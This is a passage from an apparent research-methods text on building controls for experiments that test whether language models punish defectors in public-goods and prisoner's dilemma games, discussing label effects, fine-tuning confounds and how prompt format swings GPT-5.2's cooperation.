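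### How the controls can mislead

Telling a language model that player 3 is a "defector" identifies the player but can also act as an instruction to do something about it. Stating that player 3 contributed 0 is safer. The experimenter can also state an equally prominent but irrelevant fact about a player, such as that they joined the game first. If the model fines that player too, it is reacting to a player being singled out rather than to the defection.

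The label may also add no information. *The Memory Curse* reports that some models mention defection in up to about 90% of their written reasoning and still cooperate at high rates. These models may well have already detected the defections, although counting words can't distinguish mentions of actual defections from mentions of possible ones.

Lowering the price of imposing a fine has a similar side effect, because announcing the new price reminds the model that it can impose fines. Both conditions should therefore state the price in the same words, with only the number changed. A frozen policy may have no input for the price, and it can't learn during the test that defectors now reform, so it may fail to respond to the better incentive only because it has no information about it.

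Telling a model to fine whoever held back changes the task, so obeying shows only that the model can identify the right player and carry out the fine. Failure is more informative, provided the model follows equally complicated instructions about something else.

Brief training may teach the response it was meant to uncover. *The Memory Curse* describes training Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public-goods game. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it rose in three other games as well. The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, and the paper acknowledges that the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

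To test whether training taught the agent to retaliate or uncovered an existing tendency, an experimenter can train two copies of the agent for the same number of updates. One copy is rewarded for fining players who hold back, and the other for fining players who contribute. Both must learn to use fines and to distinguish the two kinds of player. If the first copy learns much faster, the original agent probably had some tendency to retaliate already. If they learn equally fast, the training probably taught both responses from scratch.

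With a language model, the format of the prompt affects every step. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against four fixed programs. The prompt described the model as a strategic player who maximises its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers presented this description as a paragraph, a list or a table, with almost the same wording, and ran each version 30 times.

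Against a program that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points per round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. The model earned 2.00 more points per round against this program with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so the model must have cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and defected in practically every round with the table. With the list, it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table, so it defected in about 27% of rounds.

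An experimenter who compared a constant defector with this constant cooperator would get very different retaliation contrasts from the two formats. With the table, the contrast can't be above zero, because the model always defects against the cooperator. With the paragraph, the contrast equals the model's rate of defection against the defector, which could be anything up to 1. The same model could therefore look like an indiscriminate defector with the table and a retaliator with the paragraph.

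Games between two copies of the model would have hidden the effect of switching from the paragraph to the table. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a follow-up study by the same group, reports that the switch changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 59 percentage points against the four programs, but by only about 1 point against a copy of itself. With the table, GPT-5.2 still cooperated with its copy in about 97% of rounds, but it defected against the constant cooperator from the first round, before it had seen any of its opponent's moves. The prompts for the two settings therefore probably differed in some other way as well.

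The format affects some models more than others. The same switch moved DeepSeek V3.2 by only about 6 points against the fixed programs. A new model may be more sensitive, so an experimenter should repeat at least the positive control and the replay in several formats. The format can change the contrast between the two branches of a replay, so using the same format in both isn't enough.
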